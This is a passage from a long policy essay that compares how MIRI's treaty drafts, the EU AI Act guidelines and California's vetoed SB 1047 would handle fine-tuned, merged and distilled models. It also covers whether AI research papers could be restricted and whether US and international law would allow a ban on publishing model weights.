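Averaging the weights of two versions of a trillion-parameter model takes about two trillion operations, a fifty-billionth of the post-training limit. Averaging also doesn't optimise anything, so it probably isn't a "training run" under MIRI's definition. Trying thousands of mixtures and keeping the best might count as one, because the definition includes "search" methods, but most of the computation would go into testing the mixtures.

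Suppose twenty groups each fine-tune K3 on a different subject with 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just below the reporting threshold, and someone merges the results. The merged model would combine 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP of new training, almost twice the limit, and nobody would have broken a rule. Merging costs almost nothing to try, but the resulting model might not be very good. Merging usually works only for models with the same design, and the result is often worse at each subject than the specialised version.

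The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require a developer who combines the weights of several models to count the computation used to train all of them. MIRI could close most of its gap with a similar sentence. The drafters would need to add that training shared by several versions counts only once. Otherwise, merging two lightly altered copies of K2 would appear to double its training computation.

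### What counts in distillation?

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also fine-tuned several smaller models, including Qwen2.5-32B, on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, one pass through them would have taken this much computation:

| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the 32-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10^20 |
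| Generating those tokens with R1, which has 37 billion active parameters | 3.0 × 10^20 |
| Training R1 itself | 4 × 10^24 |

Under MIRI's definitions, the student's training clearly counts, and R1's own training probably does not, because it was a separate process that had already finished. It is less clear whether generating the examples counts. It seems to be a separate process if the teacher generates them all in advance, but part of the same run if the teacher generates them while the student trains. The answer makes no practical difference here, because generating the examples and training the student together use only about a ninth of the compute that a developer would have to report.

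In distillation, only the teacher model's training uses enough compute to matter, but counting it would ban far too much. Any student of R1 would exceed the 10^24 cap, even a tiny model trained on R1's outputs to sort emails. If the rules ignored the teacher's training, developers could transfer some of a strong model's abilities to a student with very little compute. The rules could count a share of the teacher's training, but nobody has a good way to decide how large that share should be.

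MIRI's definitions also allow more training compute for distilling an old model than for improving it. A company could add at most 10^23 FLOP of training to K3 in one run, but training a new student model from scratch on K3's outputs would count as pre-training, which has a limit ten times higher.

The November version of MIRI's agreement gives officials some control over distillation. Developers must hand over their training data before any run above 10^22 FLOP, and they may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical staff could leave distillation off the list, or an inspector who recognised a stronger model's answers in the data could refuse the run. The earlier draft requires access to the data but has no such list. Neither version would cover distilled models trained with as little compute as DeepSeek's.

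The European Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model, but it does count the compute used to generate examples that are not publicly available, including any the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. Publicly available examples don't count, because developers may be unable to tell them apart from other public text. This gives developers an odd incentive to publish their examples, since they could then leave the compute used to generate them out of their totals.

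### Many small runs

MIRI's limits apply to each run, and neither the definitions nor the article on training contains a rule for adding runs together. A company could post-train K3 twelve times with 9 × 10^21 FLOP each, starting each run from the result of the last. The total would exceed 10^23 FLOP, but the company would not have to report any of the runs. An inspector could argue that the twelve runs were one process with pauses, and that argument might succeed if the company had planned them together. It would be much harder to make if the runs were done by twelve strangers, each improving the model the previous person had uploaded.

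Scher and colleagues anticipated this kind of evasion for hardware. Their proposed agreement forbids states from splitting up groups of chips, or rotating chips between sites, to avoid inspection. They could write a similar rule for training by giving each model a running total of training compute that passes to every model made from it. Inspectors could then check the total for any run that a developer had to report. For runs below the reporting threshold, they would have to rely on what people disclosed about models they had altered at home.

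The EU uses a running total for the company that made the original model. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a note on the guidelines by the law firm Orrick, all later training by the original developer counts as part of the same model. All the training Moonshot gave K3 and K3.1 Pro would therefore belong to one model. The EU applies a different test to outsiders who alter a model.

### The EU's one-third rule

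The AI Act makes the "provider" of a model responsible for it. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Kimi K2, that threshold is about 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on 5.2 trillion tokens and ten times what MIRI would allow in a post-training run.

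The Commission chose a fraction because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. Training on 100 billion extra tokens takes ten times as much computation for a model with ten times as many weights, so MIRI's fixed limit restricts changes to large models much more. Modifiers who can't find or estimate the original model's training computation must use a third of 10^25 FLOP if the EU has classified the original as a systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it hasn't. If nobody could estimate K2's training computation, the limit for altering it would drop from about 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

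Few people today use more than a third of a model's original training compute to modify it, and the Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Those who do must document their changes and summarise the new training data. If the original model was classed as posing systemic risk, the EU presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must also meet stricter testing and security requirements.

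The original provider seems to remain responsible even for other people's changes if these use less than a third of the original training computation, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (general-purpose AI models, 2025). There may be an exception for people who put a modified model on the market under their own name. Several people who modify a model in turn could also avoid the one-third rule. If one adds 30% to the original computation and a second adds another 30%, neither has exceeded a third, although the model has had 60% more training.

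The Commission treats the one-third compute threshold only as an indicator of whether a change significantly affects how general, capable or risky the model is. It could therefore in principle hold someone responsible for a dangerous modification that used little compute. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

### California's attempt

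In August 2024, the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which dealt with altered models in more detail than any of the treaty drafts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model, or a derivative of it, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage.

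The bill assigned responsibility for a modified model by the size of the change. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. For smaller changes, the original developer had to consider before release what other people might do to the model. It also had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, so the shutdown rule did not in itself prevent open release.

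The list of derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and copies altered by means other than fine-tuning. It probably would have covered merged models but not distilled ones, because a distilled model is a new model rather than a copy. On one reading of a badly worded clause, a fine-tuned copy was covered only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded almost every fine-tuned model on the internet. The legislators presumably meant to cover copies whose fine-tuning cost less than that.

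Earlier versions of SB 1047 relied more on capability. Under one version, as summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a model had a hazardous capability even if that capability would appear only after fine-tuning. Another version also covered models trained with less computation if their developers expected them to be about as capable as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Legislators replaced this with the test of computation and cost, according to thezvi's blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The change gave developers more certainty, but an efficiently trained or distilled model could then have been as capable as a covered model without being covered itself.

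| | MIRI's drafts | EU guidelines | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fine-tuning | Allowed, with no report below 10^22 FLOP | No new provider below a third of the original computation | Original developer responsible, though the wording was unclear |
| Merging | Probably not a training run | Training of all the merged models counts | Probably a derivative |
| Distillation | Student's training counts; data generation unclear | Student's training and private data generation count; teacher's training does not | Student probably not a derivative |
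| Repeated small runs | No rule for adding them up | Added up for the original developer, apparently not across outsiders | No explicit rule for adding them up |

### Who should answer for a changed model?

Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, compare three approaches for the EU and the UK. Governments could regulate the people who modify models, make the original developers responsible for reducing the risks of modification, or leave the matter to the courts and voluntary guidance.

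Regulating modifiers lets a government act against the person who made a model dangerous, but there are a great many modifiers. Williams and colleagues cite a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of which seem to be altered versions of others. Some modifiers are companies, while others are students who would struggle to carry out a safety test. Modifiers may not know they have done anything risky, since fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

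Original developers are fewer and richer than those who modify their models, and they can test how a model behaves after modification. With a closed model, they can also check who is fine-tuning it and block suspicious requests. Most of these measures don't work for open weights. Making original developers fully responsible could therefore end open release of strong models even without an explicit ban, as could PauseAI's liability rule.

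Courts can deal with risks that no legislator foresaw, but only after the damage, and a victim would have the difficult task of proving that a particular modification caused it. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because people who report misuse rarely mention whether anyone had modified the model.

They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties for original developers, while monitoring whether modified models cause harm. If they do, the government could regulate a small group of modifiers. This group would include only people who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had another reason to think the result might be unacceptably risky. These modifiers would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control.

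This seems fair to hobbyists, and it would cover someone who strips the safeguards from a model. Doing that takes too little computation to fall under MIRI's limit or the one-third rule. It would do little about a criminal who never registers. For open weights, any protection against that person has to come from the decision about whether to publish the original model.

### Should ability decide?

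A capability threshold would avoid arguments about what counts as training, because finished models would be tested the same way whether they were fine-tuned, merged or distilled. It would also spare harmless projects, such as a university training K2 on 600 billion tokens of text in African languages, which would break MIRI's post-training limit without putting anyone in more danger.

However, someone can make a new derivative in half an hour, while a serious test takes much longer. People who want a dangerous model won't submit it for testing, and well-meaning people might discover that a model is illegal only after making it. A government could help protect them by penalising people only for publishing a model they knew, or should have known, was over the limit.

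Regulators could again use computation as a first filter, then test the derivatives that seem most likely to be dangerous. These would probably include models that descend from one near the limit, or that thousands of people have downloaded. Regulators could look for them on hosting sites, although Williams and colleagues leave open whether these sites should have legal duties.

Even this would detect a dangerous derivative only after its maker had it, and often after the public did. A stricter approach is to account for later improvements when deciding whether the original can be released. If outsiders can add the equivalent of a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training computation, a government that wanted no public model to exceed the ability of today's 10^24 FLOP models would have to set the limit for open release between 5 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training Kimi K2 took 15 to 60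 times as much computation as those limits would allow. The limit could be higher for models whose developers had already post-trained them thoroughly.

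## Would AI research papers be restricted too?

A published method can make a model more capable after people have downloaded it, as s1 did for Qwen2.5-32B. It can also make the next model cheaper to train. MIRI's two drafts would therefore restrict research as well as training. PauseAI suggests considering limits on publishing new algorithms, but most other proposals would not restrict papers and would adjust the compute threshold instead.

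### Why not just lower the cap?

Lowering the cap would work for a few years. At the usual rate of threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^22 in a little over four years. Training at that scale takes a week on 16 H100s, a cluster that MIRI compares to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested in a December 2025 blog post that the compute needed to catch up with existing models may fall 60-fold a year, in which case the cap would have to reach 10^22 in just over a year.

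The limit on unmonitored chips has the same problem. If methods become three times more efficient each year, a job that needs 16 H100s today would need only a fifth of one after four years, which a home computer could provide. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would rather restrict the thousands or tens of thousands of people who have the skills to improve the methods. They also worry that approaches to AI other than machine learning might need so little computation that a FLOP limit would hardly matter.

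### What Article VIII covers

In the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article VIII restricts five kinds of research:

- improvements to the methods used to create leading models, if they make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
- methods for training a model across scattered computers or on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
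- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The draft defines "methods" very broadly. The term covers the design of a model, the preparation of its training data and the way developers divide the work among chips. It excludes techniques that don't change the weights, such as prompting.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would sort restricted research into "controlled" and "banned". Researchers could continue controlled work if their government monitored it and let the division review it. States would have to prevent banned work, and could not help anyone do it or share it. The article lists funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. MIRI made this list long so that nobody could avoid the ban by spreading a project over several countries. A website that accepted a banned paper would probably count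 as hosting it, and a professor who assigned it to a class would count as teaching it.

Neither MIRI draft specifies which research is controlled and which is banned, so an author couldn't tell from the article alone whether a paper would be illegal or only supervised. The division would decide, and could later change its decision. In the earlier draft, the Director-General's 30-day emergency powers also cover these boundaries.

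The November version is narrower, restricting only research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. A better training method is restricted if it would "significantly" increase ability in that direction or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed. Other approaches to AI are no longer listed separately, but the opening paragraph still covers them. The article also permits and encourages work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, that does not advance general abilities. These changes would spare many researchers, but they make the article harder to apply, because nobody knows how far a given paper moves the field towards superintelligence.

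### Three invented papers

| Paper | Earlier draft | November version |
|---|---|---|
| An optimiser that cuts training computation by 20% | Applies: the definition names optimisers, and any gain in efficiency counts | Probably does not apply, because 20% is not a dramatic reduction |
| A method for training one model across thousands of home computers | Applies | Applies if the method would allow superintelligence to emerge outside monitored sites |
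| An interpretability study of how a model represents false statements | Does not apply unless the findings improve AI methods | Does not apply unless the findings improve AI methods a lot |

An optimiser is the part of the training software that calculates how to adjust the weights. Moonshot published a new one in its paper on Kimi K2, so these rules would affect the papers that open-weight developers publish as well as the models they release. Ten successive savings of 20% would cut the computation needed almost tenfold. The November version could therefore allow small gains to accumulate steadily, which is the first reason Scher and colleagues give for restricting research.

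Its list of approved techniques partly makes up for this. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on the list, and inspectors check the code before the run starts. The author could publish the optimiser, but nobody in a member state could legally use it in a medium-sized run until the coalition's technical staff approved it. Another benefit, according to Scher (2026) in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, is that a secret project that discovered a better method on its own chips could not use it on a large monitored cluster without showing inspectors the code.

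The list does not apply to smaller runs, where much of the discovery happens. Scher cites an investigation of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of them. MIRI's drafts would let anyone own up to twice that many chips without declaring them. But some methods show their value only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer, so someone researching in secret might struggle to tell which discoveries mattered.

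The paper on home computers is the easiest to justify restricting, because its method would directly undermine a system that relies on finding large groups of chips. But hospitals use related methods to train a shared model without pooling their patients' records, and the earlier draft would restrict that work too. Under the November version, the hospitals could argue that their method would not help anyone build superintelligence, though someone else might adapt it for that purpose.

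The interpretability study, which examines how a model works inside, appears to be allowed under both versions. Under the earlier draft, however, its author could make a restricted discovery by accident, for example by finding that a quarter of the model's layers do almost nothing. Removing them would reduce the compute needed to run the model. Article IX requires each state to set up a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries, but an author who didn't notice the implication would publish the finding without reporting it.

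### Who would watch the researchers?

Article IX requires each state to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers near the boundary, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. The Research Controls division could also interview researchers, place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations and track where people work. The earlier draft includes monitoring researchers' "whereabouts", a word the November version drops.

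In the November version, American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could oversee them to prevent misconduct. This oversight would protect the researcher from foreign officials, but someone who knew about a secret government project would probably not mention it in front of that government's officials. Both drafts also have separate, confidential channels for whistleblowers, which seem a more promising way to learn about such projects.

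Scher and colleagues think governments could keep track of many of the most important people in AI. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Including everyone who attends a leading AI conference would extend the tracking to about 70,000 people. They suggest incentives as well as penalties, and cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work.

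The November version promises "non-invasive measures". Scher's later paper goes further and lists 28 possible measures, including reviewing papers before publication, installing monitoring software on work computers, running sting operations and requiring some researchers to work in secure rooms without their phones. Scher does not endorse all of them, and warns that governments could misuse some for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. This is a serious risk when China's government is one of the two in charge, and the American government could misuse the measures too.

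MIRI's main reply is that the alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues argue that a company that built a controllable superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people unprecedented power. They also suggest narrow powers, transparency and shared control between countries as safeguards. The comparison persuades only people who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. Others would see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection from a speculative danger.

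### What the other proposals would do about papers

PauseAI suggests considering limits on publishing methods for decentralised training and algorithms that make training or running models much more efficient. It lists these limits as long-term policy, for a time when someone might train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars. PauseAI compares enforcement to existing bans on illegal pornography, but the comparison is weak because police can often match a copied image against a known one, whereas someone can rewrite a training method in different words or code, or explain it over the phone.

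The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* does not mention research papers. Miotti's treaty relies on regular reviews of the cap. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, similarly proposes that an international agency set legally binding limits on computation, which it could adjust as algorithms improve. These plans would restrict researchers much less, but they would eventually have to impose very low limits on everyone else.

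### Can safety research survive the rules?

Safety researchers often use the same methods as other AI researchers, and their discoveries can make models more useful. Training on human feedback began partly as a way to make AI do what people want, and it later helped turn language models into popular chatbots. A rule restricting research that makes models more capable might well have applied to it. Safety researchers may also need to experiment on more capable models than the agreement would allow.

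Article IV lets officials make exceptions for "safety evaluations", and the earlier draft invites states to help pay for research on interpretability and on making AI follow human intentions. But neither version of Article VIII has a general exemption for safety research. A broad exemption would be easy to abuse, since almost any developer could describe a training method as a way to make models more reliable.

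The deeper disagreement is whether stronger AI would help solve the safety problem. If it would, a research ban could delay both the danger and the solution. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI capable of solving the hardest problems might already be too dangerous to trust, and that relying on one would be an irresponsible gamble. They would accept slower safety research in exchange for more time.

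Another objection is that several people often make the same discovery independently, so suppressing one paper may delay a discovery by only a few months. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking, and that some might share results through underground networks. It predicts that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. Scher, less optimistic, guesses that total effort on advanced AI research would fall to 1% to 10% of its former level. Even 1% could be a lot if the remaining researchers were unusually able, or had AI systems to do much of the work.

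### What nuclear secrecy achieved

Nuclear research is one of MIRI's main precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen, unless officials chose to release it. Applying the same approach to AI would raise a free-speech problem in the United States because it would ban speech before publication, which *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls a "classic prior restraint".

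In 1940, before the law required physicists to keep such work secret, Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was not pure enough, got a discouraging result and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German project, but withholding the paper had little downside and may have helped.

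However, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He took this as a sign of secret research and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Spies supplied much of what the journals had left out, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Secrecy also held back peaceful work. American, British and Soviet scientists researched fusion power separately until the late 1950s, when their governments declassified the research and the scientists found they had been pursuing many of the same ideas.

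The scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium probably did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than keeping the physics secret. Chips play a similar role in MIRI's plan, but better methods reduce the number of chips needed. Gas centrifuges had a similar effect on uranium enrichment, because they use much less electricity than the older plants and are easier to hide. The United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research in 1960, but in the 1970s A. Q. Khan took designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

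Cryptography is a closer comparison because, like much AI research, it needs only people and computers. Scher and colleagues note that American export rules treated cryptographic techniques as military goods until 1996, and that officials have imposed hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patents. These restrictions did not stop the field, and secrecy did not prevent independent discovery. British government mathematicians secretly invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, in the early 1970s, and American academics independently published the idea in 1976.

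### Would a release ban last without research limits?

A release ban could work for several years without limits on research papers, but it would protect people less each year. Suppose the ban covers a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train. A group with 16 H100s would need about 200 years to train an equally good model today, so it could realistically only download or steal one. If training methods improve threefold a year, then after five years the same group could train one in about ten months. If they improve 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 13 years for the training time to fall to one year. People would also keep using new papers to improve the models they had already downloaded.

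That delay might be enough for a government worried mainly about hacking, but not for MIRI, which wants a halt that could last for decades.

Limits on AI research would probably need a ban on the open release of capable models. Scher expects that by the time any agreement takes effect, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. Anyone with the weights of a capable enough model and some unmonitored chips could then continue banned research in private, with no colleagues to report them. Scher therefore lists rules on releasing weights as one way to keep such models from spreading, although MIRI's own drafts contain no such rule.

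## Would a ban on publishing weights be lawful?

The US Congress could probably ban the publication of dangerous models' weights, as long as the law had clear criteria and let developers challenge decisions in court. This is a prediction, because the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or weights are speech. International human rights law leaves room for a narrow ban, but perhaps not a broad one. Governments already use export controls for dangerous technology, but these usually exempt anything public.

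### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that restrict freedom of speech, and it clearly protects research papers. The argument that it also protects weights relies on lawsuits from the 1990s, when Americans needed a licence to export encryption software and the government treated posting it online as exporting it.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish either his paper about it or its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. Bernstein sued and won. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It left open whether the same was true of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear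 the case, but never ruled again because the government let Bernstein post his work. The withdrawn opinion is still famous but is not binding precedent.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, involved Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

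Weights are more like object code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people don't use weights to communicate with each other, and that even a skilled engineer can't read them. At 3,000 characters a page, a printout of Kimi K3 would run to about a billion pages. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that nobody writes the weights, because an automated training process produces them. Mark and Scher agree that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they think it does protect the algorithms used to train them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, MIRI's web page for their paper, calls the analysis a starting point because the subject is outside the team's expertise.

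Another essay in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, disagrees, arguing that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also advised the US government in formal comments that it might have to tailor any rules on open models to satisfy the First Amendment (CDT, 2024).

A ban might also infringe the rights of a model's users. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that what models write is protected speech. Rozenshtein accepts that a government could not ban a video game just because its object code isn't speech, and that a similar argument might protect the use of AI models. But most people use AI through a company's service and don't need the weights. This is a good defence of a release ban, but not of Miotti's treaty, which forbids people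 to use a model above the cap in any form.

### What the government would have to prove

The government's task would depend on how a court classified the ban.

| If the court decides that | The government must show | Prospects for a release ban |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights is not speech | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim | Very good |
| Publishing weights is partly speech, but the law targets what they do | An important aim and a reasonably close fit ("intermediate scrutiny") | Good |
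| The law targets what models say | A compelling aim and a narrowly drawn law ("strict scrutiny") | Uncertain |
| The ban is a classic prior restraint | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Poor on present evidence |

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how a court could uphold a ban even if weights are partly speech. The case concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program's source code was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the law targeted what the program did. Mark and Scher list several similar decisions, including one against an engineer who argued that free speech protected the export of nuclear simulation software.

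These cases dealt with specific kinds of software. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma note in *Untangling AI Openness* that governments have tried to restrict encryption and DVD-unlocking tools but have never come close to outlawing open-source software in general. A ban on every model above a certain size would be much broader than the restrictions in those cases.

The choice of threshold could therefore affect which test applies. A compute threshold doesn't depend on the content of a model's output, so a court would be more likely to apply intermediate scrutiny. But a compute threshold also bans harmless models, which would be a serious weakness under strict scrutiny. A capability threshold fits the danger better, but regulators often measure capability by reading a model's answers, and Mark and Scher think a court might see this as regulating content. Regulators could reduce that risk by testing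 whether a model can break into a simulated network instead of grading its answers about viruses.

If strict scrutiny did apply, Mark and Scher would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher compare open release to this kind of support because a dangerous model would also give such groups abilities they lacked. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because a company that posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with terrorists. The charity meant to work directly with the groups, and the court stressed that people could still speak independently on any subject.

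### The hydrogen bomb article

A prior restraint stops someone from publishing rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The usual test from that case is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people.

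The government persuaded one judge that it had met this test. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, reasoning that such destructive information could endanger the right to life and end free speech. Six months later a small newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on it.

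Mark and Scher doubt that a speculative danger from AI would meet the same legal test, and the evidence on current models falls well short of it. Hong and colleagues' trial found no clear effect of AI on beginners' laboratory work in biology. To stop Kimi K3.1 Pro, a government would have had to explain why its release would do irreparable damage when DeepSeek had already published a model that scored higher on the same hacking test.

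The order against *The Progressive* became useless as soon as someone else printed the secret, and an order against publishing weights would become nearly useless once a single copy was online. Until then, weights are easier to keep secret than the design of a bomb, because nobody can reconstruct them by reading and asking questions, as Morland did with the bomb design.

### Writing a licence that would survive

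A licensing system is easier to defend than a complete ban. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. Mark and Scher also advise lawmakers to assume that the First Amendment applies. They list four safeguards that courts have required when people need a licence to speak: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden of proof on the government.

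Several of the treaty proposals, including those from Miotti and PauseAI, place the burden of proof on developers, but an American court might place it on the government if weights count as speech.

MIRI's November draft might also fail to guarantee access to a court. It is hard to see how an American company could appeal to an American court if the Chinese inspector refused to approve its training run. Even in court, the company might have no First Amendment claim, because training a model is further from speech than publishing one. It would have a stronger claim if the inspector demanded that it keep the weights private.

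A test that no model passes would not necessarily be unlawful. The Lawfare article on AI safety laws argues that California's SB 1047 rules might have been unconstitutional if officials had rejected safety certificates without reading them or deliberately set impossible standards. But it finds an honest test that every model happened to fail acceptable, just as a state can ban outdoor fires in a dry year even if this stops protesters from burning effigies. Mark and Scher are more cautious. They think an outright moratorium on development comes dangerously close to a classic prior restraint if the First Amendment protects AI.

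A president probably could not create such a system alone. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to have clearly authorized any government agency decision of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would need to pass a new law.

### A treaty cannot override the Constitution

Putting the ban in a treaty would not avoid these problems, because the Constitution ranks above treaties in American law. *Reid v. Covert* (1957) concerned two American women whom military courts had tried for killing their husbands, servicemen stationed in Britain and Japan. The government defended the trials partly by citing its agreements with those countries. The Supreme Court ruled for the women, and its main opinion said that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits.

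The United States could therefore promise other countries a ban that its own courts would not allow. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot cite its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty, so the United States would be in breach even though it had no lawful way to comply.

One solution is a reservation, a statement that a state does not accept part of a treaty. The United States made one when it ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992. The covenant requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, but the reservation exempts the United States from taking any action that would restrict speech that its Constitution protects. China might reasonably object to a similar reservation on weights, because it could leave Moonshot under a stricter ban than its American competitors.

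The treaty's text could instead allow for constitutional limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this for surprise inspections. A government must give inspectors as much access as it can, but it may take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property. A similar clause could let each country choose its own licensing procedure, as long as the same models stayed unpublished everywhere.

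### What human rights law would allow

Article 19 of the covenant protects the right to share "information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers". This right could cover weights even if American courts decide that they aren't speech. Governments can restrict expression to protect national security, public order, public health or other people's rights, but only by law and only when necessary. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, adds that restrictions must be proportionate and that governments should use the least intrusive measure that would work.

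A law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. The terms "transfer" in Miotti's proposal and "deployment" in PauseAI's are too vague, so national laws would have to be more precise. A ban on possessing models trained with more than a certain number of FLOP would be especially hard to justify, since owners often can't find out how much computation a model's training used.

The tests of necessity and proportionality would favour a narrow ban. A government could more easily justify banning the release of a model that had just carried out a complete attack on a realistic network than banning the release of every model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, which would include models much weaker than those already public. It would also have to explain why a milder measure, such as the restricted downloads for approved researchers that Özcan and colleagues suggest, would not be enough.

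A ban would be hardest to justify for models that are already public. In the 1980s, British courts ordered newspapers not to print material from *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1991 that the orders were acceptable at first, but not after the book had come out in the United States, because its contents were no longer secret. A European court might apply the same reasoning to a ban on hosting Kimi K3. A government could reply that taking down the main download pages still makes the model harder for casual users to get.

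The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires states to respect the freedom needed for scientific research. The right to these benefits does not entitle everyone to a copy of every model, and states can limit it by law for the general welfare. But a ban would be easier to defend if scientists in poorer countries could still use the strongest models, for instance in a sandbox, than if they had to depend on what American companies chose to sell them.

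The United States has ratified only the civil rights covenant, and China only the economic one. Neither country's courts are likely to strike down a release ban because of either covenant. These rights would matter more in Europe, where people can take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights.

### Why export control is an awkward basis

Many governments already require licences to export certain goods, software and technical knowledge. Forty-two countries, including the United States and most of Europe, coordinate their lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. The lists exempt software and technology "in the public domain", meaning anything available without restrictions on passing it on, which includes many open-weight models. All members would have to agree to change the exemption. The arrangement is also not legally binding, and China does not belong to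 it.

American rules have a similar exemption for published software and technology, which reflects First Amendment values, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The exemption had an odd result when the United States first tried to control weights, through the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It mostly concerned chips, but it also created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* quotes the aim of storing the most advanced American models abroad "only under stringent security conditions".

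The rule did not apply to published weights, a gap that a LessWrong post calls *The Open-Weight Paradox*. A company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in India, but not to post them for the whole world, including India. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains the practical reason, which is that nobody can contain the distribution of weights after publication. The exemption probably made little difference at first, because even gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI published later that year, took only about a twentieth of the rule's computation limit.

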